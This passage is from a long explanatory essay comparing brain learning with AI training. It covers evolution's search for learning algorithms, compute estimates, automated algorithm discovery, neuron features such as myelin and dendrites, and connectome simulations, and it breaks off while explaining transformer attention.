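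In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offers a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, and the model has a limited number of layers for building one idea on another before it must produce its next word. Any notes it wrote would be as unintelligible to it as the textbooks, because its connections would not have changed. A human student would also be confused at first, but would begin to understand the same sentences after some weeks of study.

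One participant replies that writing notes does get around the limit on layers. The model can work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and start its next thought from that explanation. Reinforcement learning could train it to write better explanations. Another participant points to a system that the company Sakana published in February 2026, in which one network reads a document and immediately produces changes to another network's connections. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning.

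Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so Byrnes's prediction is still a guess. If it came true, it would count against freezing a model's connections, not against backpropagation, because an engineer could keep training the model on the textbooks, mixed with older material to prevent forgetting. Brains may do something similar, because the hippocampus replays recent experiences during sleep. People clearly have an efficient, automatic way to keep learning, but it may depend as much on replay and separate memory systems as on the learning rule at each synapse.

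### Using less energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 20 years that comes to 3,500 kilowatt-hours, including everything the brain does besides learning. AI companies seldom publish comparable numbers, but Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 took 30.8 million chip-hours on chips rated at 700 watts. If the chips ran at full power, they used about 22 million kilowatt-hours, or roughly 6,000 times as much as the brain uses in 20 years.

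The brain's algorithm explains at most part of this difference. The brain's hardware also saves energy, because synapses store a connection's strength where they use it, whereas computer chips spend much of their energy moving numbers to and from memory. The model was also trained on far more text than any person could read. And a company can copy a trained model, while every person has to learn to read from the beginning. Divided among 100 million users, the training energy would come to about a fifth of a kilowatt-hour each, not counting the energy to run the model.

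### Byrnes and Hinton

Byrnes believes that the cortex has a learning algorithm AI researchers haven't found. The latest statement of this view, *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), describes the "secret sauce" of human intelligence as a large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centered on the cortex and "different from and more powerful than" large language models. A central argument is that people invented farming, science and rockets with a brain design that has hardly changed since they lived on the savannah. No program based on an existing theory of the cortex comes close to doing that.

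Those failures show that nobody fully understands the cortex, but not that its rule for changing connections is better than backpropagation. The missing part could be the brain's memory systems or the built-in goals that train the cortex, which Byrnes assigns to a separate "steering" system. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes a related objection. It argues that even if human-level AI needs a new paradigm, it will very likely still use neural networks and probably deep learning, so in the article's family tree of AI methods it may share a fairly recent ancestor with today's chatbots.

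Hinton spent decades looking for the brain's learning algorithm, assuming it was better than backpropagation, and then changed his mind. On a panel at CBMM, an MIT center that studies intelligence, he said that networks trained with backpropagation can "pack a lot more knowledge into a lot fewer weights". He suspected they were a better form of intelligence that could not evolve because it needed too much energy, so people had to build it. He told Universities Canada more cautiously that the brain's algorithm was "possibly not as good".

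The largest Llama 3.1 model supports his observation. It has 405 billion connections, while a human brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses, about 250 times as many. Yet the model can recall facts about more subjects than any one person.

But the brain has far more connections relative to its experience than Llama does. Llama trained on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, or 37 for every connection. A 20-year-old has lived for 630 million seconds and has roughly 160,000 synapses for each one. Llama therefore has to compress its training data, whereas a brain can use many more connections if that helps it learn faster from limited experience. Engineers see part of this effect without changing the learning rule, because larger networks of the same design usually need fewer examples to reach the same performance.

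This weakens both arguments. The brain may learn from less data partly because it is so large, and language models may store more per connection because they are trained on so much text. A fair comparison would give the brain's learning rule and backpropagation the same number of connections and the same experience, but nobody can run one without knowing the brain's rule. Although there is strong evidence that people learn more from less data, there is only weak evidence that a better synaptic rule is the reason.

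### The cortex came late

Suppose Byrnes is right that the cortex runs a better algorithm. The six-layered cortex exists only in mammals, whose ancestors separated from those of birds about 300 million years ago, when brains were already at least 200 million years old. A learning rule that first appeared with this cortex came too late to have made neurons, the first brains or simple associative learning hard to evolve, but it would be a candidate for a later hard step.

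A learning rule specific to the neocortex would not be a very convincing candidate for a hard step. Crows solve difficult problems with a forebrain that lacks the neocortex's six layers, and octopuses do so with a brain that evolved separately from ours. Either these animals have good learning rules of their own, or their kind of intelligence doesn't need the cortical rule. The cortical rule might still be necessary to get from a crow's intelligence to a human's.

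An early innovation would matter more if the cortex only enlarged something much older. Perhaps the first vertebrates, or even the worm from which vertebrates and octopuses both descend, already had a good way to send individual corrections to neurons, and mammals just built more tissue that used it. Harnett's method could help test this, because researchers could in principle give fish or birds the same kind of task and look for opposite signals in neurons with opposite roles.

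## Must engineers repeat evolution's search for learning algorithms?

Animals inherit their learning algorithms. Natural selection searches among these algorithms over many generations, and each animal learns during its life using the one it was born with. Researchers call the slow search the outer loop and the animal's learning the inner loop. If engineers had to run the outer loop themselves, AI might be too expensive to develop, even if evolution didn't need a lucky accident to find these algorithms.

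### How learning can speed up evolution

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) presents the classic small model of the two loops. Each simulated organism has a network with 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement of them is useful. For each connection, a gene sets it correctly, sets it incorrectly or leaves it open. The organism tries up to 1,000 random settings of its open connections and stops if it finds the useful arrangement.

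Without learning, an organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. Selection has nothing to favor until some organism gets all 20 right, and a random arrangement has about a one-in-a-million chance of that. Learning changes the odds. Half the genes start out open and a quarter start out wrong, so about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes. One with ten correct genes and ten open ones has 1,024 settings to try and a 62% chance of finding the right one in time. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

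$$w = 1 + 19\left(1 - \frac{g}{1000}\right),$$

where $g$ is the number of guesses it needed. Success after 400 guesses gives 12.4, compared with 20 for an organism born with the right connections and 1 for one that never finds them. Organisms with fewer open connections tend to succeed sooner, so selection can now favor genes that are only partly right. The offspring inherit only the genes, never the settings that a parent learned.

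Hinton and Nowlan's run showed less than many readers thought. Wrong genes disappeared, but many open ones remained, because an organism can learn the last few connections so quickly that being born with them gives little advantage. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, point out that this shows only that selection favors learning. They reran the model many times, continuing each run until every organism had the same genes. All 20 correct genes took over in about one run in six with learning, compared with an estimated one run in about ten million without it.

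An innovation that looks hopeless for blind selection may evolve fairly easily in animals that already learn. Hinton and Nowlan caution that this effect matters only where evolution has no gradual path to the innovation without learning, and they admit that nobody knows how common such cases are. The organism must also be able to recognize success. Learning may have made later innovations easier, but it can't explain where the first learning algorithm came from.

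### A slow learner that trains a fast one

Evolution may not have had to find every learning algorithm that animals use. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, propose that one learning algorithm can produce another within a single brain. In their theory, dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, until it has a fast learning algorithm of its own.

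They tested the idea on a task that the psychologist Harry Harlow gave to monkeys in the 1940s. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food, and got six tries before Harlow brought out a new pair. At first the monkeys learned each pair slowly. After hundreds of pairs, they guessed once on each new pair and then chose correctly almost every time, because they had learned how this kind of problem works.

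Wang and colleagues trained an artificial network with feedback loops on a version of the task, using prediction errors like those of dopamine neurons. The network's inputs included its last choice and the reward that followed. During training, the network developed a fast way of learning that nobody had programmed. It could still learn new pairs after one guess when its connections were frozen, because the activity circulating in its loops preserved information about what had just happened.

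NeuWrite West's *How the brain learns to learn* notes that the network improved much as the monkeys did, but that this doesn't show that the brain works like the model. An experiment on mice has since given the theory some direct support. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) interfered with synapses' ability to change in one part of the frontal cortex. The mice no longer got better at the task from day to day, but mice that were already experts could still adjust from one choice to the next. That is what one would expect if slow learning changes synapses and fast learning depends on neural activity.

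If the theory is right, evolution only had to find a slow reward-learning rule and a network with loops, and the network then acquired other learning algorithms through experience. Engineers can use the same approach instead of searching for each algorithm.

### The price of rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to rerun the evolution of nervous systems. They assumed 10<sup>19</sup> insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10<sup>25</sup> neurons alive at any time. Simulating one neuron takes from about 1 to 10<sup>10</sup> operations per second, depending on the level of detail. They estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. The bottom of that range looks too low, since one operation per neuron per second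 would already give 10<sup>34</sup>.

Even at 10<sup>31</sup> operations per second, a year's run would take 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude language models the company released in 2026 used under 10<sup>26</sup>. The smallest version of the rerun would need at least three trillion times as many operations as one of those models.

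Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made similar estimates in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She estimated that all nervous systems since they first evolved have performed about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. Her smaller "genome anchor" estimate was roughly 10<sup>33</sup> operations. It assumed that an AI system would need about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and that each training example would span years, because natural selection acts on whole lifetimes. She also estimated how much computation one brain performs between birth and adulthood.

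| What the estimate covers | Operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to adulthood (Cotra) | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 (Kaplan) | Under 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Genome anchor (Cotra) | 10<sup>33</sup> |
| Rerunning evolution, low figure (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> |
| Rerunning evolution (Cotra) | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Rerunning evolution, high figure (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

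These figures for evolution are closer to a ceiling than to a forecast, because natural selection is an inefficient search for intelligence. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and much of the selection is for traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. In a dangerous environment, a clever animal may also die before it benefits from its intelligence. An engineer could avoid all this and give simulated animals gradually harder intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom say this could lower the figures by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, for all anyone knows. The low figure needs a reduction of more than 12 orders of magnitude to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, so their uncertainty covers both a hopeless search and an easy one.

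Stopping the simulation at the Cambrian, on the grounds that animals had good learning rules by then, wouldn't help much either. Simulating 200 million years instead of a billion reduces the computation by only a factor of five, though the seas of that time may also have held far fewer neurons, which would reduce it further. The estimates could also be too low, because they leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings, and because one rerun would not be enough if evolution was extremely lucky.

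### What fits in a genome

Whatever evolution found had to be encoded in DNA, a point the neuroscientist Anthony Zador emphasized in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). The human genome has about three billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome holds about six billion bits, or about 750 megabytes.

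A list of the human brain's connections would not fit in the genome. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits. With 100 trillion synapses, the list would need 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The roundworm *C. elegans* could fit such a list in its genome. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so the list would take about 60,000 bits, and its genome holds 200 million.

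The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a 
complete wiring diagram. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck and thinks it is useful, because it favors wiring rules that work in many situations. He still suspects that many animals rely more on inherited wiring than on clever learning algorithms, since they can walk, hide or hunt soon after birth.

The size of the human genome limits how complicated an inherited learning algorithm can be. The algorithm has to fit in 750 megabytes along with the instructions for building the rest of the body, and much of the genome probably has no function. An algorithm that needed a separate rule for every brain connection would not fit.

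But a short algorithm can still be hard to find. A random 100-bit password is short, yet there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possibilities to try. Hinton and Nowlan's problem was only 20 bits long, and their simulated evolution never solved it without learning. The genome's size rules out an enormous algorithm, but a small one could still have been hard to find. How hard depends on whether partly correct versions already help, which can't be determined from the genome's size.

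### Letting computers search

Engineers have tried using evolutionary search to find learning algorithms. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google evolved small learning programs that started empty. Each program had three parts, one to set itself up, one to make predictions and one to learn from the answers. The search repeatedly copied a promising program, changed the copy at random and discarded the oldest program. On simple practice tasks, it found two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation, though nobody had built these in.

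An automated search, as well as people, has thus discovered backpropagation independently. Real's team found that good programs could be as rare as one in a trillion, and that evolution's advantage over random guessing grew as the tasks got harder, so partly correct programs must have been useful. But the search was helped by starting with the matrix operations that neural networks are made of, much as the people who discovered backpropagation already had the mathematics they needed.

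A more ambitious search looked for a reinforcement learning rule. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, described their DiscoRL system in *Nature*. Its learning rule is itself a neural network, which starts out random. The search goes roughly like this:

1. Many game-playing programs use the same rule to learn, each in its own game.
2. The rule looks at a program's actions, rewards and predictions, and sets targets for what the program should do and predict next time. Some of the predictions have no assigned meaning, so the rule can find its own use for them.
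3. The system measures how well the programs play after learning.
4. It works backwards through their learning to calculate how a small change in the rule would have improved their play, and changes the rule accordingly.

After discovering a rule, the researchers freeze it and use it to train new programs from scratch. Programs trained with a rule found on 57 Atari games scored 13.86 on those games, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 1. The score averages the middle half of the results, so a few very high ones can't inflate it. It beat the scores of all earlier reinforcement learning rules, including those used in MuZero.

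The same rule also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used to find it, which suggests that it had not just specialized in Atari. A rule found using a larger and more varied set of games performed better. Some of the predictions that the rule developed, without people designing them, anticipated large rewards and moments when the program was about to become less certain what to do.

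The search took little computation compared with evolution. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that Disco103, the version trained on 103 games, took 2,048 processor cores 60 hours. Even at full speed, those cores would have performed only about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a thousandth of 10<sup>26</sup>. One reason is that Step 4 uses backpropagation to calculate which way to change the rule, whereas evolution makes random changes and keeps those that help animals leave more offspring. DiscoRL could not have discovered backpropagation, because it needs backpropagation to run.

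### What happened when others tried

Gaspard asked whether people even need to supply the games. In GREMLIN, random neural networks generate the games, and a DiscoRL-style search looks for a rule for learning to play them. Programs trained with the resulting rule outscored programs trained with the untrained rule on all 26 games tested, including six made by people and not used in the search. But DQN, a method that people designed more than a decade ago, did better on all six. In a simulated moon landing, the average scores were −185 for the untrained rule, 47 for GREMLIN and 188 for DQN.

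This was a single run with less than 1% of the experience that DiscoRL's Atari search used, so a longer run might do better. More surprisingly, Disco103 also lost to DQN on four of the six games. Gaspard used much smaller networks and shorter training than DiscoRL's designers did, which may explain the losses, but a learning rule that was better in general should have done well under those conditions too.

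Disco103 has also had mixed results in team games. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used it to train pairs of programs to navigate together. The pair's score rose by 1.07 points, but the trained program scored 0.12 points lower with its original, untrained partner than it had before training, so the improvement did not transfer. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook a standard hand-designed method, including with unfamiliar partners.

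Other researchers let language models propose the algorithms. Goldie, Wang and colleagues found in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) that this works with few trials if the model starts from a good existing algorithm. Such searches usually test tens of candidates. An evolutionary search for a training method called Lion had to test 30,000 in a single run, although it also started from methods people designed.

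AI agents that write and test code can search more freely, but in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (2026), Goldie and colleagues report that the algorithms these agents find often do worse on new problems than on the ones used to develop them. Agents that start with complete code may also just adjust its settings, while starting from empty files can be too difficult. Newer agents may well do better.

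| Search | What people supplied | What the search had to find |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Mathematical operations, a three-part layout, practice tasks | A whole learning program |
| DiscoRL | Neural networks, backpropagation, a way to replay experience, scored games | What the networks should learn to do and predict |
| GREMLIN | DiscoRL's method and a recipe for random games | The same |
| Language models | Usually a working algorithm, plus everything the model has read | A better version of some part |

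Searches that have accomplished more began with more human input. AutoML-Zero began with the least and got as far as small neural networks like those of the 1980s. These projects show that engineers can build on what people already know, but none shows that a computer could find a good general learning algorithm from scratch with a reasonable amount of computation.

### Is training more like evolution or like growing up?

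How much of evolution's search engineers must repeat depends on whether training a model corresponds to evolution or to a childhood. If it corresponds to evolution, they may need a search on the scale of the trillions in the table. If it corresponds to a childhood, they only need a learning algorithm as good as the one a child inherits, and people can write that by hand.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes argued that training a model is more like childhood than evolution. In his analogy, the training code corresponds to the genome, the trained model to the adult brain, and engineers' invention of new training methods to evolution. Byrnes expected engineers to keep inventing these methods mostly by hand, because an automated search has to run a whole "lifetime" of learning to test each candidate. Oh and colleagues expect automated methods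 to take over more of this work. DiscoRL is some evidence for that, although people designed most of what it runs on.

The sizes of training code and trained networks fit Byrnes's picture, as does the amount of computation used in training. Training code is short, like a genome, and produces a network with far more numbers than the code contains. Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 100 times Cotra's figure for a human upbringing, but less than a trillionth of any estimate for evolution in the table.

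Language models start with random connections, however, so some of their training must make up for what evolution gives a baby. Training also enables them to learn in a new way, from the text in their context window, much as Wang and colleagues' frozen network learned new pairs of objects. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI described training as the outer loop and this kind of learning as the inner loop, a description in which training resembles evolution.

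In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues against the idea that AI will suddenly become far more capable because humans did. Pope thinks the comparison fails because evolution and AI training differ in what they pass on. Evolution could adjust only the genome, once a generation, while brains learned constantly and lost nearly everything at death. If a brain changes once a second, it changes some 800 million times in a 25-year generation. Human abilities rose sharply when culture let people keep what others had learned. AI training can't get a similar jump from preserving learning, because it already changes the model's connections directly and the developer keeps them.

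The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that AI could make a sudden leap by some other route, even if Pope is right about how humans made theirs. That is a fair objection to Pope's forecast, but it doesn't refute the point about inheritance. Hinton and Nowlan had explained that animals can't pass on what they learn because it is far too complicated to calculate which genetic changes would make a brain grow with the new connections already in place. A computer can pass on what it has learned by copying a file.

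So training resembles a childhood in the resources it uses and in having its learning rule supplied beforehand. It resembles evolution in starting with random connections and producing a fast learner. It differs from both in how it keeps its results, because developers can start the next round of training from a finished model, whereas children have to learn for themselves what their parents already know.

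## Which features of real neurons can a computer do without?

Engineers who want to copy a brain have to decide which features of real neurons to include. Some features only solve problems that living cells have. Others, such as spikes, branching dendrites and the chemicals that change how neurons respond, might be part of how brains compute.

### Why signals in axons are slow

An axon is the long fiber that carries a neuron's signal, a brief electrical pulse called a spike, to other cells. Sodium ions flow in through channels in one stretch of membrane, and the current travels along the inside of the axon until it has charged the next stretch enough to open the channels there. Hartline and Colman (2007), in *Rapid Conduction and the Evolution of Giant Axons and Myelinated Fibers*, explain that the spike's speed is limited mainly by the resistance inside the axon and the amount of charge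 the membrane takes up before its channels open.

One remedy is a wider axon. The resistance falls with the square of the diameter, but a wider axon also has more membrane to charge. The speed $v$ of a bare axon therefore grows only with the square root of its diameter $d$:

$$v \propto \sqrt{d}.$$

Doubling the speed takes four times the diameter and sixteen times the cross-section.

The other remedy is myelin, an insulating sheath made of many layers of fatty membrane. The insulated stretches need much less charge, so the current quickly reaches the next gap in the sheath, where fresh ions flow in and renew the spike. In all but the thinnest fibers, myelin makes signals at least ten times as fast. A bare axon would have to be 100 times as wide for a tenfold gain in speed, which Hartline and Colman illustrate by asking readers to imagine a spinal cord 100 times as thick.

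| Path of the signal | Speed (meters per second) | Time to travel one meter |
|---|---|---|
| Thin bare axon in a mammal | About 1 | 1 second |
| Giant bare axon of a squid | About 20 | 1/20 of a second |
| Fastest myelinated axons in vertebrates | About 100 | 1/100 of a second |
| Fastest myelinated axons in shrimp | Over 200 | Under 1/200 of a second |
| Electrical cable | About 200 million | 5 billionths of a second |

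*The figures for vertebrates and shrimp with myelin come from Hartline and Colman. The others are standard textbook values.*

The two bare axons roughly fit the square-root rule. The squid axon is about half a millimeter wide, roughly 500 times as wide as the thin one, so by the rule it should carry signals about 22 times as fast (the square root of 500).

### Insulation evolved several times

Giant axons occur in animals as different as tube worms, squid, crayfish, insects and fish, mostly in circuits for quick escape. Myelin is rarer, and Hartline and Colman find it in jawed vertebrates, segmented worms such as earthworms, and two groups of crustaceans, shrimps and tiny copepods. Vertebrate cells wrap it around the axon in a spiral, whereas shrimps and copepods build it in closed rings. Hartline and Colman infer that it arose separately in each of the three main branches of bilaterians.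 *Saltatory Conduction along Myelinated Axons Involves a Periaxonal Nanocircuit* puts the likely number of origins at four.

Useful partial versions of myelin also seem possible. Hartline and Colman cite a prediction that sealing random patches of a single membrane layer over half of an axon would speed up its signals by about 20%. But they know of no living animal with an intermediate form.

A recent discovery makes vertebrate myelin look more like a lucky accident. Ghosh, De Almeida and colleagues found that rodents need RNA from an ancient virus-like stretch of DNA to make myelin (*A retroviral link to vertebrate myelination*, 2024). The RNA helps switch on the gene for one of myelin's main proteins. The team found similar sequences in all jawed vertebrates and showed that they help control myelin in zebrafish and frogs too.

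But this accident may have happened more than once. *Oligodendrogenesis in Evolution, Development and Adulthood* notes that the viral sequences are more alike within a species than between species, which suggests that several lineages acquired them independently. The protein they control also seems to be missing from lampreys and hagfish, so it probably evolved within the vertebrates and was never present in earthworms or shrimp. If so, an animal can make myelin without the viral sequence or the protein.

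Fast axons have evolved more than once, which suggests that they are easy to evolve in animals that already have neurons. They are even less of an obstacle for engineers, because a faster axon delivers the same signal sooner without changing the rule for updating synapses. Neural activity can alter myelin and so adjust when signals arrive, but a program can represent a delay as a number. Animals don't need myelin to learn well either. Honeybees and octopuses are good learners, and nobody has reported myelin in insects or molluscs.

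### Are spikes more than a way to cover distance?

A stronger stimulus makes a neuron fire more often, but each spike stays the same size. Spikes are good for sending signals over long distances because an axon renews them at full strength along the way, whereas smoothly varying voltages fade as they spread along a fiber.

Most of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* don't fire spikes, as Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) note in *The digital sphinx*. These neurons use smoothly varying signals, as most artificial units do. The worm can still learn by association, so simple learning doesn't seem to depend on spikes. Larger brains may carry information in the exact timing of spikes, but a program can store a time as a number.

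### How complicated is one neuron?

An ordinary artificial unit adds up its inputs and applies one function to the total. A pyramidal neuron in the cortex receives thousands of inputs on its dendrites, and inputs that arrive close together on the same branch can amplify each other. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured how large an artificial network has to be to imitate a detailed simulation of one such neuron from a rat. They fed the simulation random inputs and trained networks to predict, to the millisecond, when it would fire.

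A single artificial unit could imitate a model neuron that just adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. Imitating the pyramidal neuron took seven layers of 128 units, or 896 in all. The 2021 version of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* gives a range of five to eight layers. Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, channels that open only if the nearby membrane is already active. Without them, one layer of 128 units was enough.

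The size of the network needed to imitate a neuron depends partly on how well the network's design suits the task. A large imitator therefore doesn't show that a brain is a network of deep networks, or that AI's simple units leave out most of the brain's power. Beniaguev and colleagues call their result an upper bound, because a much smaller network might do as well. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues soon reported one in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023). It has slowly fading internal memories, and one version groups neighboring inputs as a dendrite's branches do.

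| Network imitating the same simulated neuron | Adjustable numbers | Numbers per input |
|---|---|---|
| Beniaguev and colleagues' deep network | About 10 million | About 7,800 |
| A standard network with feedback loops | 266,000 | 208 |
| Network with fading memories | 53,000 | 41 |
| The same, with grouped inputs | 8,000 | 6 |

*All four predict spikes about equally well. The simulated neuron has 1,278 inputs.*

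An ordinary artificial unit has about one adjustable number per input. Going by the figures in the last row, the rat neuron is therefore about six times as complicated, rather than thousands of times.

Even a perfect measure of this complexity wouldn't show that the brain needs it. Chip designers use equations with hundreds of adjustable numbers to predict the current through a single transistor, but a computer program depends only on whether the transistor is on or off. Much of a neuron's response may likewise be a side effect of its chemistry. The Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences' *In the Spotlight*, which describes the 2021 study, leaves open which of these abilities brains use. Even if brains use all of them, engineers can replace one complicated unit with many simple ones.

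Dendrites may also add computation without adding a new way to learn. In Beniaguev and colleagues' account, a neuron learns only by changing its input synapses, and the deeper layers of the network that imitates it stay fixed. The error signals that other researchers have found in mouse dendrites are better evidence that dendrites matter for learning.

Engineers might still benefit from more complicated units. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) gave networks a fixed total of adjustable numbers and varied how many units shared them. A moderate number of moderately complicated units did best on two tasks, adding two spoken digits and predicting the next character of Wikipedia text. When they quadrupled the total for the text task, the best design grew from 512 units with 15 internal memories each to 1,024 units with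 25 each.

This suggests that the simplest unit isn't the best choice when a network's size is limited, at least in this kind of network. But networks of simpler units also learned the tasks, though less well for their size, and the researchers trained all the networks with a version of backpropagation. In preliminary tests, Spieler and colleagues found a similar trade-off between the number and size of certain components in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Engineers can find a good balance by trial and error, without knowing how dendrites work.

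### Chemicals that change how neurons respond

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond, often many neurons at once. Serotonin, dopamine and many neuropeptides can act this way. They are part of the reason a hungry fly and a well-fed one react differently to the same smell, although their brains have much the same wiring.

This effect is easy to reproduce in a program. Suppose a unit responds when its total input exceeds 0.5. The smell of food contributes 0.4, so the unit stays silent. If hunger multiplies every input by 2, the same smell contributes 0.8 and the unit responds. One number can change the behavior of a thousand units without altering any of their connection strengths. Engineers don't need the chemicals, but anyone copying a particular animal has to find out which chemicals it uses, when it releases them and which cells respond.

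### Simulated worms and flies

The worm *C. elegans* shows how hard it is to copy a brain. Biologists published a nearly complete map of its wiring in 1986. In 2010, the engineer Giovanni Idili made a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole brain, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, and the OpenWorm project grew out of it. Sixteen years later, OpenWorm's design document *DD002* (2026) still lists realistic crawling as a goal, which requires the simulated worm's movements to come within 15% of measurements from living worms.

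BAAIWorm, a simulation described by Peking University, goes further in some ways. It connects a detailed model of the worm's neurons to a body and a simulated world, where the worm's behavior responds to differences in food concentration. But the wiring map doesn't include the strengths and delays of the connections, so the designers had to adjust them repeatedly until the model's activity matched recordings from real worms.

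Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced in March 2026 that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. In its video, a virtual fly walks toward food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model with about 140,000 simple spiking neurons and 50 million connections taken from a real fly's wiring map. An earlier version without a body had already reproduced parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming, so the map contains useful information.

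However, the brain model controls the legs only indirectly, by steering separate controllers that have learned to imitate walking flies. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and uses them to steer the controllers. What the simulated fly sees has little effect on what it does. Eon Systems also lists what the model largely leaves out, including dendrites, the variety of ion channels, hormones, hunger and learning.

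To show how misleading such videos can be, Brunton and colleagues gave the fly's body the wiring of a worm. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the body to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained an artificial network by reinforcement learning to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The result walked very much like a fly. All the learning took place in the artificial network, and Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring.

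In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga similarly says that nobody can tell whether Eon's fly model is more accurate than a random network without more details from the company. Philip Shiu, who leads engineering at Eon, agrees that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly." Better maps will help with part of the problem. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system in June 2026, including local circuits outside the brain that help control its behavior.

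These difficulties could mean that simple model neurons leave out something essential and hard to design, but missing measurements explain them at least as well. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't directly show how strong the connections are, how each cell responds or where neuropeptides travel outside synapses. A simulation with thousands of guessed values would probably fail even if its model neurons had all the right features.

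Copying a brain is also a stricter goal than building AI, because a copy of a worm has to behave like a worm for the same reasons a real worm does, while an engineer only needs a system that works. Brunton and colleagues' simulated fly failed as a copy, yet an artificial network with no biological detail learned to coordinate six legs. A wiring map alone is not yet enough to reach AI by copying a brain, and none of these simulations yet shows how an animal learns.

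### Chips that send spikes

Some engineers have built computer chips that use spikes. In an ordinary network, a unit with 1,000 inputs performs 1,000 multiplications at every step. On a spiking chip, a unit does most of its work only when a spike arrives. If 20 of its inputs fire, it adds only their 20 connection strengths. Like a brain, the chip also saves energy by storing connection strengths close to where it uses them.

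The savings can be large. IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip ran a million spiking units on less than a tenth of a watt. In 2021 Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed several years of work with the company's Loihi chip and found that it used far less time and energy than ordinary processors on some problems in which few units were active at once or the timing of spikes mattered. Conventional deep networks gained little or nothing from running on it.

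Spikes are an inefficient way to send exact numbers. A unit that sends one of 100 levels by counting its spikes needs about 100 time steps, and a typical message takes around 50 spikes. Each receiving unit then performs about 50 additions instead of one multiplication.

Spiking units are also harder to train, because they have the same sharp thresholds that held up Widrow's group in the 1960s. Engineers commonly train them with backpropagation by treating the threshold as a smooth slope. Loihi can also adjust connections on the chip with local rules like Hebb's, but the leading language models learn by backpropagation on conventional chips.

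## What do working AI systems show about which innovations are needed?

The leading language models of late 2026 have no spikes, dendrites or dopamine, and their connection strengths normally don't change while people use them, so anything they can do is possible without these features. Their abilities are therefore a more direct guide to what engineers need than the history of animals is.

### What a leading model consists of

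The companies behind the leading models don't publish their full designs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model of that name in September 2026, credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what people want). Most models with public designs are transformers, and the basic recipe goes like this:

1. A program splits text into words and pieces of words, and turns each piece into a list of numbers.
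2. The lists pass through many layers of simple units. In each layer, a step called attention lets every piece gather information from the pieces before it.
3. In pre-training, the network predicts the next piece of a huge amount of text, and backpropagation adjusts the connections after each error.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, something scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely.

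Attention is the newest of these ideas. For each piece of text, the network computes a query $q$ (what this piece is looking for), a key $k$ (what it offers to others) and a value $v$ (the information it passes on). Leaving out a scaling factor, the piece with query $q$ gives piece $j$ a weight of

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q\cdot k_m}},$$

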